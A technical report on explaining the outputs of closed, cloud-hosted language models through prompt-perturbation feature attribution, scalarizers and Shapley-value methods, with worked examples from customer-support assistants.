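# Explaining the outputs of closed, cloud-hosted generative models: feature attribution and surrogate models

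## What a hosted model reveals, and what an explanation of its output is

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other media in response to a written request, called a prompt. Many of the most widely used models, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are closed and cloud-hosted. The company that trained the model keeps it on its own servers, and everyone else sends prompts over the internet and receives outputs. Outsiders never see the weights, which are the billions of learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, or the intermediate values the model computes while producing an output.

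Outsiders may still need to explain a particular answer. For example, a shop may want to know why its chat assistant turned a customer away, or a regulator may want to know whether an applicant's name affected a screening tool's result. They can use two families of methods. Feature attribution changes parts of the prompt and measures how the output changes. Surrogate modelling studies a stand-in for the hosted model, either a simple model fitted to imitate it or a more open existing model. We call the hosted model the *target model*, the company that runs it the *provider*, and an organisation that builds a service on top of it the *deployer*.

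### How a reply comes about

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(t) = exp(logit of t) / (sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. A *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of P(t). It is zero if the token has probability 1, and more negative the less likely the token is. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log P(t) = logit of t − C, where C is the same for every token at that position.

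Suppose the shop's assistant is about to answer a customer who wants to return some boots, and its first token can only be "No" (with a logit of 2), "Yes" (1) or "That" (0). The softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, or log-probabilities of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The same prompt would therefore get a reply that starts with "Yes" about one time in four.

*Temperature* is a setting that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "No" rises to 87%, at 2 it falls to 51%, and close to zero the top token wins practically every draw. This matters for explanation because chance can look like influence. If someone deletes a word from the prompt and the answer flips from "No" to "Yes", the deletion may have had nothing to do with it. (Many image generators work differently, starting from noise and removing it step by step, but a caller can vary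 their prompts and compare the results in the same spirit.)

The customer's message is only part of the text that the model works on. The deployer places a *system prompt* before it, with the shop's rules and tone of voice. OpenAI states in *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, that system and developer instructions take precedence over the user's. The service may also insert passages it finds in the shop's files, or the result of a tool call, such as a lookup in the order database. Many current models then generate working text, called the reasoning, before the visible answer. According to OpenAI, the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the customer pays for but does not see.

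OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers that check for cyber and biology misuse while the model generates a reply, and that can block the reply or delay it by several seconds. A refusal may therefore come from a classifier rather than the model, so an explanation based on changing the prompt applies to the whole service.

The customer can vary only the message about the boots. The shop can also vary the system prompt, the files and the tool results, and it can request the retrieved passages through OpenAI's interface. Neither the customer nor the shop can edit the hidden reasoning.

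### Four levels of access

Explanation methods differ in what they need from the target model. Each level in the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Access | What the caller receives | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The generated answer | Changing the prompt and comparing answers; fitting a surrogate to the answers; asking the model for its reasons |
| Top-K log-probabilities | Log-probabilities of the K likeliest tokens at each position | The same methods with a graded score, so that small effects show |
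| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary | Comparing whole distributions, including tokens that the model would almost never produce |
| Weights and activations | The model itself and its intermediate values | Gradients, attention maps, activation patching, circuit analysis |

The entries in the last row all require access to the model's internals, so no prompt can obtain them from a hosted model. A gradient is the rate at which the output score changes when the numbers that represent an input token change slightly, and it is computed by working backwards from the output through the weights. Attention maps record how strongly the network draws on each earlier position when it processes a later one. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal value with the value from a different run and observes the effect. Circuit analysis traces which components jointly produce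 a behaviour.

A caller who receives only text can still estimate an answer's probability by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting how often that answer appears, but this is slow. If "No" has a true probability of 67%, a hundred calls give an estimate with a standard error of nearly five percentage points, and halving that error takes four hundred calls for each version of the prompt.

Log-probability access removes most of this cost, and Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper from Meta, show why it is worth more than it looks. Subtract the log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No" and the constant C cancels. The difference, the log-odds, equals the difference between the two logits: 2 − 1 = 1 in the example. Inside the model, a logit is the dot product of the final internal state z, a long list of numbers, with a fixed list u that belongs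 to the token. So

log P(No) − log P(Yes) = z · (u_No − u_Yes)

and two numbers from the interface give an exact reading of the internal state along one direction. The reading is also narrow. If a change to the prompt shifts z a great deal, but at right angles to that direction, the log-odds do not move and the change scores zero.

The other restriction is K, the number of likeliest tokens for which the interface returns a figure. If "Yes" is not among them, the subtraction fails. Chlenski and colleagues kept to classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few known labels. They expected many more missing values in open-ended writing, which is most of what people use these models for.

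### What the main interfaces return in late 2026

Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their experiments because, they wrote, neither exposes any log-probabilities to end users. For Claude, this report relies on their statement. For GPT-5, the statement was too broad. The original GPT-5 did not return log-probabilities, nor had OpenAI's reasoning models since o1-preview, according to a contributor to the developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. But developers in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, ran their own tests and got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. Support was unreliable. In one survey of the four models, requests for two or more alternatives per position produced server errors on all but GPT-5.1. A user in a third thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list whenever the request also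 forced the answer into a fixed data format, as someone sorting texts into categories would want to do.

In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature parameters from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so callers of those two models get only text and cannot reduce the randomness. OpenAI's interface also rejects "none" for the later GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so they would have the same limits if the rule still applies.

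Switching reasoning off to obtain log-probabilities has a price: it changes the thing under study. An explanation of the quick answer need not hold for the answer that the same model gives after ten thousand tokens of working. Nor would log-probabilities on the final answer settle the matter if a provider returned them with reasoning switched on. The probability of an answer given the prompt is a sum over all the reasoning texts r that the model might have generated:

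P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r)

The log-probability of the answer token measures the last factor, for the one r that the software sampled. If that r ends by concluding that the boots are past the deadline, "No" will have a probability close to 1, and that probability will reflect almost nothing about what in the prompt led to the conclusion.

Google has moved in the same direction. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". By 2026, users were reporting that newer models lacked the feature. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities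 but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply said that this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. The feature may be unreliable on older models too, since a user in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* saw it fail on 2.5. Forum posts are limited evidence, but one user copied out the error message, "Logprobs is not supported for this model", which leaves little doubt about that model.

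The closed models that Chlenski and colleagues could test were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All three predate the flagship models of late 2026, so it is realistic to assume that the most capable hosted models return only text.

Providers have also restricted access to reasoning text. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean keeping rivals from training on the reasoning, and objected that developers could no longer see how the model had evaluated a complex prompt. OpenAI's hosted models still return only a summary of their reasoning, and only on request. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Anthropic's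 current developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and the interface for the newer Claude models omits it unless the caller requests it. Several of these newer models may refuse prompts that try to elicit their reasoning in the visible answer.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are the exception. Anyone can download them, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says developers can access their raw reasoning for analysis and safety research. For its hosted models, OpenAI limits how reasoning carries over from one request to another, and describes those limits as partly a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Fitting a surrogate is distillation on a small scale. Providers will probably not reopen these channels to help outsiders explain their models' outputs.

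### Three meanings of "why did it say that?"

The assistant tells the customer that she cannot return the boots, and the shop's manager asks why. The manager may want to know which parts of the input mattered, such as the purchase date from the order lookup rather than the customer's remark that the boots pinch. She may want to know which training data made the model inclined to apply deadlines strictly. Or she may want to know which components of the model's internal computation compared 41 days with the 30-day limit and raised the score for "No". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides its chapter on explainability in much the same way.

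Outsiders can use feature attribution and surrogate models to study how a hosted model's output depends on its input. Tracing an output to training data requires that data and usually the weights, and studying the internal computation requires the access listed in the bottom row of the table. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, two models might both depend on the purchase date but process it in quite different ways. Chlenski and colleagues therefore describe the attribution they measure as the causal effect of changing the input, and "not a complete internal mechanism".

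### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what influenced the output, and *plausible* if it seems convincing to a person. An explanation can have either property and entirely lack the other.

Suppose the customer had mentioned wearing the boots once, and the assistant replied, "No, I'm afraid we can't take back worn boots." Suppose also that the shop has log-probability access. With the original prompt, the log-odds of "No" over "Yes" are 1.0, or about 2.7 to 1. Deleting the sentence about wearing the boots lowers them only to 0.9. The shop then restores that sentence and changes the purchase date in the order record from 41 days ago to 10. The log-odds fall to −1.6, or about 5 to 1 in favour of "Yes". The stated reason was plausible, since most people would accept it, but it was unfaithful because the answer depended mainly on the date, which nobody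 could have discovered by reading the reply more closely.

Plausibility and faithfulness therefore need different tests. A researcher can measure plausibility by showing explanations to people, without querying the target model, but measuring faithfulness requires querying the model again to check whether it behaves as the explanation implies.

Access to a model's internals, such as its attention weights, does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. Chlenski and colleagues compared open models and found that their attention maps over a prompt agreed closely. But one model's averaged attention typically accounted for about half a per cent of the variation in how another model responded when the researchers removed sentences from the prompt. Because this comparison runs across models, it does not directly test whether attention explains the model it came from. It does suggest that an open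 model's attention is a poor guide to why a closed model responds as it does.

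## Scoring a text answer so that it can be explained

To find out how much the purchase date mattered, the shop changed it and compared the log-odds of "No" before and after. All feature attribution relies on this kind of comparison, so each output needs a numerical score. A classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories, produces one with every prediction. For example, deleting the word "prize" might lower a spam filter's probability of "spam" from 0.92 to 0.40, a drop of 0.52.

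A generated paragraph comes with no such number. The assistant might answer the original prompt with "No, I'm sorry, it has been 41 days since you bought them", and a changed prompt with "Unfortunately, our return period has ended". One sentence can't be subtracted from the other, so a function called a *scalarizer* turns each answer into one number, usually its closeness to the original answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared six scalarizers in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, as part of MExGen, their framework for explaining summaries and answers that a model bases on a supplied text.

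### How probable is the original answer now?

One scalarizer ignores whatever the model would say to the changed prompt. It keeps the original answer y, which has ℓ tokens, and measures how probable that answer is given the changed prompt x:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Each term is the log-probability of one token of the original answer, given the changed prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. If the answer is a single token, the formula reduces to the log-probability that a classifier would supply. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses the total instead. It scores a prompt token by dividing the answer's probability given the full prompt by the answer's probability when that token could have been anything, then taking the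 log.

Suppose the refusal is 20 tokens long and mentions "41 days", and the shop changes the purchase date to 10 days ago. The probability of the opening "No" falls from 67% to 16%, which lowers its log-probability by 1.4 and the average log-probability of the 20 tokens by 0.07. The probability of the token "41" falls from 90% to 0.1%, because nothing in the prompt supports it any more, and this lowers the average by another 0.34. If no other token changes probability, the date gets a score of 0.41, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the quoted number rather than from the "No".

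On a hosted model, the top-K limit can prevent this scalarizer from working, because the interface may return no log-probability for a token with a probability of 0.1%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore assume access to the full vocabulary. The interface must also score text that the caller supplies, because the log-probabilities returned with a newly generated answer apply to that answer rather than the original. For the open model Granite 3.3, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used an IBM service that could return log-probabilities for submitted text without generating anything. Shilpika and colleagues note that such probabilities are easy to get when a model runs locally rather than through a vendor's interface.

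### How close is the new answer to the old one?

A caller with text-only access has to run the changed prompt and compare the new answer with the original. The table describes the five text-only scalarizers that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested. Its last two columns show how closely each one matched the log-probability scalarizer in identifying which parts of a prompt mattered most. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

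| Scalarizer | What it computes | Correlation with log-probability, news summaries | Correlation with log-probability, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Turns each answer into a list of numbers, an embedding, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | Embeds every token in its context, pairs tokens across the two answers and scores the match | 0.58 | 0.47 |
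| Entailment log-odds | Uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| BARTScore | Gives the new answer to a second language model and measures how probable that model finds the original answer | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| SUMM | Works like BARTScore, with log-odds from a summarization model | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The text-only scalarizers agreed much more closely with each other, at 0.68 to 0.95 on the summaries and 0.77 to 0.89 on the questions. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because BARTScore and SUMM, the pair at 0.95, ran on the same underlying model. An auditor who gets the same ranking from several of these scores should not treat them as independent confirmations.

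Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where available, and BERTScore as the closest substitute, with embedding similarity about as good. I would not put much weight on the exact correlations. They come from two small open models, with 306 million and 770 million parameters, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on a hosted model that withholds its log-probabilities. A low correlation also does not show that either score is wrong, because log-probability measures how likely the model still is to produce the exact original wording, including the "41", while the text-only scores mostly try to measure whether the new answer resembles the old one.

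Scoring an answer by its resemblance to the original can understate the most important changes. For example, if the original answer is "Your refund is approved" and a crude embedding only counts words, "Your refund is not approved" contains all four original words plus one more, so its cosine similarity is 4 / (√4 × √5), or 0.89. The paraphrase "Yes, you can have your money back" shares only "your" and scores 0.19. Trained embedding models recognise paraphrases far better, but they can still place a reversed decision close to the original because both answers are about the same refund. A unit that flips the decision may then get a lower score than one that changes the small talk.

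An entailment model should catch the reversal, because the two statements contradict each other. It needs to run in both directions, though. "Your refund is approved" follows from "Your refund is approved and will arrive on Friday", but the longer statement does not follow from the shorter one, so a one-way check could miss the omission of the arrival date. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore took the geometric mean of the two probabilities before converting it to log-odds. Entailment doesn't measure tone, so a manager who wants to know why the assistant was curt would need a different scalarizer.

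### The whole answer, one sentence, or this rather than that

A score for the whole answer combines the decision, the stated reason, the apology and the offer of a discount code, though the manager may care about only one of these. With log-probabilities, she can average over the tokens of a single sentence and leave the others out. PartitionSHAP, an existing attribution tool, produces a separate set of scores for every output token. These scores are additive, so summing them over the output tokens explains the total log-probability of the answer.

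A single sentence of an answer is harder to score separately with text-only access, because the answer to a changed prompt may have no matching sentence. If the original reply offered a discount code and the new one doesn't, the caller has to decide how to score the missing sentence. One workable rule is to record 1 if the reply offers a code and 0 if it doesn't.

That rule is already close to a *contrastive* question, which asks why the model gave this answer rather than a particular alternative. For "No" rather than "Yes", the natural scalarizer is the log-odds. Changing the purchase date moved the log-odds by 2.6, and deleting the sentence about wearing the boots moved them by 0.1. Neither figure depends on the quoted "41". With text-only access, the shop can label each reply as a refusal or an approval and compare the refusal rates over repeated calls. It also needs a rule for replies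 that are neither, such as a request for the order number.

An explanation depends as much on the alternative the answer is compared with as on the answer itself. The purchase date may explain why the assistant refused the return rather than approving it. But if the manager asks why it refused rather than offering an exchange for a larger size, the customer's remark that the boots pinch may matter. Both explanations could be correct, even though the prompt and reply are the same.

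### One prompt, many answers

So far we have assumed that each prompt has one answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues could assume this because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Hosted models usually return a random sample instead, and on long tasks the samples can differ greatly. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents search simulated particle-physics data for a hidden signal, and ran each configuration 16 times. With identical data and instructions, the GPT-4.1 agents reported a non-zero signal in only four of 16 runs. Explaining one of those four reports would reveal little about what the system usually does.

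The explanation therefore has to cover a distribution of answers, which affects even the simplest calculation. Suppose the shop scores each new reply by its similarity to one saved reply. The baseline has to come from fresh calls with the original prompt, whose replies might average only 0.85. Deleting an irrelevant word would also give about 0.85. If the shop instead used a baseline of 1, the saved reply's similarity to itself, the word would appear to be worth 0.15.

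*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses this comparison in a method called distribution-based sensitivity analysis. For each token in the prompt, the method finds a few *nearest neighbours* (tokens with similar embeddings) and substitutes them one at a time, so "boots" might become "shoes". It then samples many answers to the original prompt and to each changed prompt. The similarities among the original answers show how much the model's answers vary by chance. Comparing these with the similarities between the original and new answers shows whether the substitution caused any further variation.

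The method summarises the comparison with the *energy distance*, which is twice the average distance between answers from different groups, minus the average distance within each group. If answers are 0.20 apart on average within each group and 0.30 apart across the groups, the energy distance is 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.20. The energy distance should be near zero if the substitution has no effect. The method also computes a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. It averages the energy distance and the p-value over the neighbours and over every place where the token occurs.

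In a medical example, Rauba and colleagues listed the five words with the largest effects and found that none of the effects was statistically significant. A coloured map of the prompt would still have shown five "important" words. They took the lack of significance as a sign that the model was stable, which may be right, though too few samples would produce the same result. When they compared token rankings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation varied widely with few samples and stabilised with more. The method has no known correct answers to test against, and because it compares embeddings, it can also miss a change from "approved" to "not approved".

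### What the noise costs

Suppose scores vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one unit lowers the true average by 0.05. With n calls for each version of the prompt, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/n). For 0.05 to equal two standard errors, √(2/n) must be 0.25, which gives n = 32. Removing each of 20 units in turn gives 21 versions, counting the original, so the shop needs 672 calls to explain one reply.

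The shop can make fewer calls because all 20 comparisons use the same baseline. If it makes 80 calls for the original prompt and 20 for each changed version, the total falls to 480 and the standard error stays the same.

Even then, two standard errors is a weak threshold. If none of the 20 units had any effect, we would still expect about one to pass by chance. A unit with a true effect of exactly 0.05 would pass only about half the time, since its measured effect is as likely to fall below 0.05 as above it. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes roughly twice as many calls.

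Scoring a fixed answer by its log-probability avoids most of this expense, except with models that reason before answering, because each call may produce different reasoning.

### Why temperature zero does not solve it

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, which should leave only one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) attributes the remaining variation to the logits, which can shift slightly depending on which other customers' requests the server processes in the same batch and which machine handles the request. The log-probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for the single-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks. When two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change the top token, and everything after that token may then differ.

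*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs among identical requests was about 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Changing the prompts raised these shares to 0.57 and 0.27, so some of the variation seen after a prompt change would have occurred anyway. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text, whether or not the prompt had changed.

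Many newer models do not offer a useful temperature setting. GPT-5 does not let users choose a temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). In that study's three runs of GPT-5 on the same task, the overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases varied for 10 of the 43 requirements. A stable average is of little use to someone who wants to explain one particular answer. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature, but the value has no effect. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), two identical requests to that model with the temperature at zero both produced correct final answers, but the derivations differed and the reasoning lengths were about 13% apart.

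A *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, would help where an interface accepts one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues fixed the seed for two of their models. But the logits can still shift when the seed is fixed. A caller who sets neither a seed nor a temperature also may not know what values the service uses. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) covers calls to five hosted models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and lists the default settings as unknown because the interfaces did not show them.

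*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests making runs repeatable by either hosting an open model locally and controlling these sources of variation, or storing the replies and reusing them. Only the second method works for a closed model. Stored replies let another person check the arithmetic behind an explanation, but the explanation still depends on which replies the model happened to return.

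## Feature attribution: removing parts of the prompt

Anyone who can edit the prompt can remove a piece, rerun the model and measure how much the answer changes, using a scalarizer to turn each answer into a number. A *unit* is a piece that receives its own score, such as a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole retrieved document. A *perturbation* is a version of the prompt with some units missing or changed. A unit's *attribution score* measures how much it contributed to the original answer.

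Suppose a software company's support assistant refuses to upgrade a customer's plan. Three units in its prompt look relevant. Unit A, "invoice 45 days overdue", and unit B, "no payment for six weeks", come from the customer's account record. Unit C, "no upgrades while a bill is unpaid", comes from the company's rules. The company tries all eight combinations of keeping or removing these units, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and scores each answer by how close it is to the original refusal.

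| Units kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.70 |
| C | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.70 |
| A and C | 1.00 |
| B and C | 1.00 |
| A, B and C | 1.00 |

### Leave-one-out

The cheapest method removes one unit at a time. Write v(S) for the score when the prompt keeps only the units in the set S, and N for the set of all units. The *leave-one-out* score of unit i is

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

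Removing A leaves the score at 1.00, so A gets 1.00 − 1.00 = 0. B gets 0 for the same reason. Removing C lowers the score to 0.70, so C gets 0.30. By these scores, the company rule mattered and the unpaid bill did not.

Yet removing A and B together lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.30. Both units report the same unpaid bill, so the prompt still contains that information when only one is removed. Leave-one-out misses their joint effect because it never removes both. Real prompts contain a lot of this redundancy because account records, retrieved documents and earlier messages tend to repeat one another.

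The zeros correctly show that the assistant would still have refused without the line about the invoice, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the customer's payment record had no influence.

Leave-one-out can also assign too much credit. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives an example with two units that score 1 together and 0 in every other combination. Removing either unit drops the score from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each a credit of 1, for a total of 2, even though the units score only 1 together.

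### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's payoff among the players. Imagine adding the units to an empty prompt one at a time and crediting each with the rise in score when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
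| A, C, B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C, A, B | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | **0.317** | **0.317** | **0.267** |

The averages add up to 0.90, the gap between the full prompt's 1.00 and the empty prompt's 0.10. A and B now share the credit for the unpaid bill. The same calculation without listing the orders is

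φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of units, |S| is the number of units in S, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S arrive before i. With three units it equals 1/3 when S is empty or holds both other units, and 1/6 when S holds one of them.

Several methods already used this formula to explain predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued for preferring it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered all explanations that start from a baseline and add a fixed score for each unit present, and showed that only the Shapley value has three desired properties. *Local accuracy* means that the baseline and the scores add up to the model's output for the full input. *Missingness* means that a unit absent from the original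 input scores zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a unit's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination, its score must not fall. Their proof builds on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young.

Naudot and colleagues use a more traditional list of properties. *Efficiency* is another name for the adding-up property. *Symmetry* requires equal scores for units that contribute equally to every combination, and the *null player* property requires a score of zero for a unit that never changes the result. Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry and the null player property but not efficiency.

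*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness proof takes the function v as given. The proof establishes how to divide the credit only after someone has chosen how to score an answer and what to put in place of a missing unit, and both choices can change the attribution scores a great deal. Local accuracy also requires the baseline and attribution scores to add up to the true value only for the full prompt. For a prompt that keeps only units A and C, adding their scores to the baseline predicts 0.68, but the true value is 1.00.

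Shapley values are also a poor guide to the effect of editing the prompt. A and B tie for the highest score, but a manager who deletes only A will get the same refusal as before. Leave-one-out is better for predicting the effect of a single edit, while Shapley values are better for finding out which information the assistant drew on.

Because the model's replies are random, "A and C" may score 1.00 on one call and 0.90 on another. That score enters the calculation of all three Shapley values, so if the software calls the model afresh each time, terms that should cancel may not. Naudot and colleagues prove that fresh calls break the guarantee that the Shapley values add up, and that storing one result per combination restores it, without reducing the noise.

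### Estimating Shapley values from a sample

Exact Shapley values need a score for every combination of units. Three units have eight combinations, and twenty have 1,048,576. The usual shortcut is to draw random orders of the units and average each unit's credit across them. In the upgrade example, A's credit is 0, 0.60 or 0.70 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a hundred random orders would estimate its average with a standard error of about 0.03. For a prompt of 20 units, a hundred orders take at most about 1,900 calls, not counting any repeats to average out randomness in the replies.

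Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, use a different sampling scheme, which needs only text output:

1. Split the prompt into n tokens or longer pieces, and save the model's response to the full prompt.
2. List the n prompts that each lack exactly one piece.
3. Add a random sample of other combinations. A setting called the sampling ratio fixes its size as a share of all possible combinations.
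4. Send each of these prompts to the model and compare the response with the saved one. The comparison uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rarer words more weight, and takes the cosine similarity.
5. For each piece, subtract the average similarity of the prompts without it from the average similarity of the prompts with it.
6. Normalise the results and colour the prompt accordingly.

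(The printed pseudocode takes the smaller of n and the requested sample size, which would leave no random combinations at all. Presumably the larger was meant.)

Step 5 omits the Shapley formula's weights for the size of each combination. Applied to all eight rows of the upgrade table, it gives 0.325, 0.325 and 0.275 before normalisation, which game theorists call Banzhaf values. They add up to 0.925 instead of 0.90. The discrepancy is small here, but it grows when the method uses few combinations. With only the three prompts from step 2, C gets 0.30 while A and B each get −0.15, as though the overdue invoice had counted in the customer's favour.

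Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from a public collection, reasoning that a good method should give these words low scores. On average, real words scored 0.033 higher than inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words, and 0.017 when they assigned scores at random. I find this weak support, because random scores can't distinguish real words from inserted ones, so a gap of 0.017 suggests that about half of TokenSHAP's 0.033 could be chance. The abstract also claims better agreement with human judgments, but neither of the paper's two experiments measures this.

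The second experiment compared sampled scores with "true" Shapley values. Sampled scores were more accurate than scores from the step 2 prompts alone only at sampling ratios of about 0.4 or higher, which means 409 prompts for ten words and 419,430 for twenty. On a prompt of realistic length, a user will therefore get results close to leave-one-out, with the same difficulty handling redundant units.

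### Removing only neighbours, then zooming in

Another way to save calls is to assume that units interact mostly with the units next to them. L-SHAP, one of the algorithms in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' MExGen framework, adapts a method from *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018). To score a unit, it removes sets R of up to K neighbours from within M positions on either side, and records what removing the unit itself adds:

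score(i) = Σ (k = 0 to K) of the average, over sets R of k neighbours, of [ v(N without R) − v(N without R and i) ]

Monteiro Paes and colleagues set both M and K to 2, so no prompt loses more than three units. Many of the required prompts are used for several units. By my count, 20 units need 159 different prompts, including the original, and 40 units need 339, so the number of prompts grows linearly, whereas in the exact calculation it doubles with every added unit.

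If A, B and C are next to each other, L-SHAP gives each of them three times its Shapley value, because it adds the averages for k = 0, 1 and 2 without dividing by three. This doesn't change their ranking. But if the account record puts A at the top and B thirty lines down, L-SHAP never removes them together, and both score zero again.

Naudot and colleagues analyse a related shortcut, which computes Shapley values inside a small window while everything outside it stays in place. Sliding a window of two units along A, B, C gives them scores of 0.35, 0.175 and 0.30. A and B play identical roles, but A scores twice as high as B because B also shares a window with C.

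I think L-SHAP improves modestly on leave-one-out, and it needs several times as many model calls. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the parts of each input that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the output score fell. A larger drop is better. L-SHAP produced the larger drop in four of five pairings of model and dataset, for example 21.2 against 18.4 and 14.7 against 14.1, and the two methods tied at 59.9 in the fifth.

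MExGen also saves calls by scoring whole sentences first, then splitting only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scoring the mixed set again. It split at most three sentences in the summarization tests and only one in question answering. For a file of 40 sentences with 20 words each, removing every word in turn would take 800 calls. Splitting only three sentences into words would take 137 calls, with 40 in the first round and 97 in the second (37 unsplit sentences and 60 words).

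Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *CafGa* that a decisive phrase may sit in a sentence that the first round ranked low. Redundancy increases this risk. If the first round uses leave-one-out, the sentences that contain A and B score zero, and the method never tests the phrases inside them.

### What to put in the gap

All these methods need some way to make a unit absent, and each way measures something slightly different. Deletion is the simplest, but it can leave text that nobody would write. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* gives the example of "It not heartwarming", which a method must score to judge the word "not". A sentiment classifier returns a number for any string, but a support assistant that receives a garbled sentence may ask the customer what she means. Because that reply looks nothing like the original refusal, the deleted word gets a high score only because removing it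 broke the grammar.

C-Shapley, the second method in that paper, avoids such gaps by scoring only unbroken stretches of text around the word, such as "not heartwarming". This suits short reviews and classifiers better than assistants, since an assistant given two words from the middle of a support request would probably also reply with a question.

Masking replaces the unit with a neutral marker. This marker is common in the training data of models that fill in masked words, but a chat model may treat it as ordinary text, perhaps as a sign that someone has redacted the account record. Rewriting replaces the unit with other text that keeps the prompt fluent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to generate replacements and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. A fluent replacement can also restore the fact it was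 meant to remove. If "invoice 45 days overdue" becomes "invoice 60 days overdue", the model still refuses and the unit appears irrelevant.

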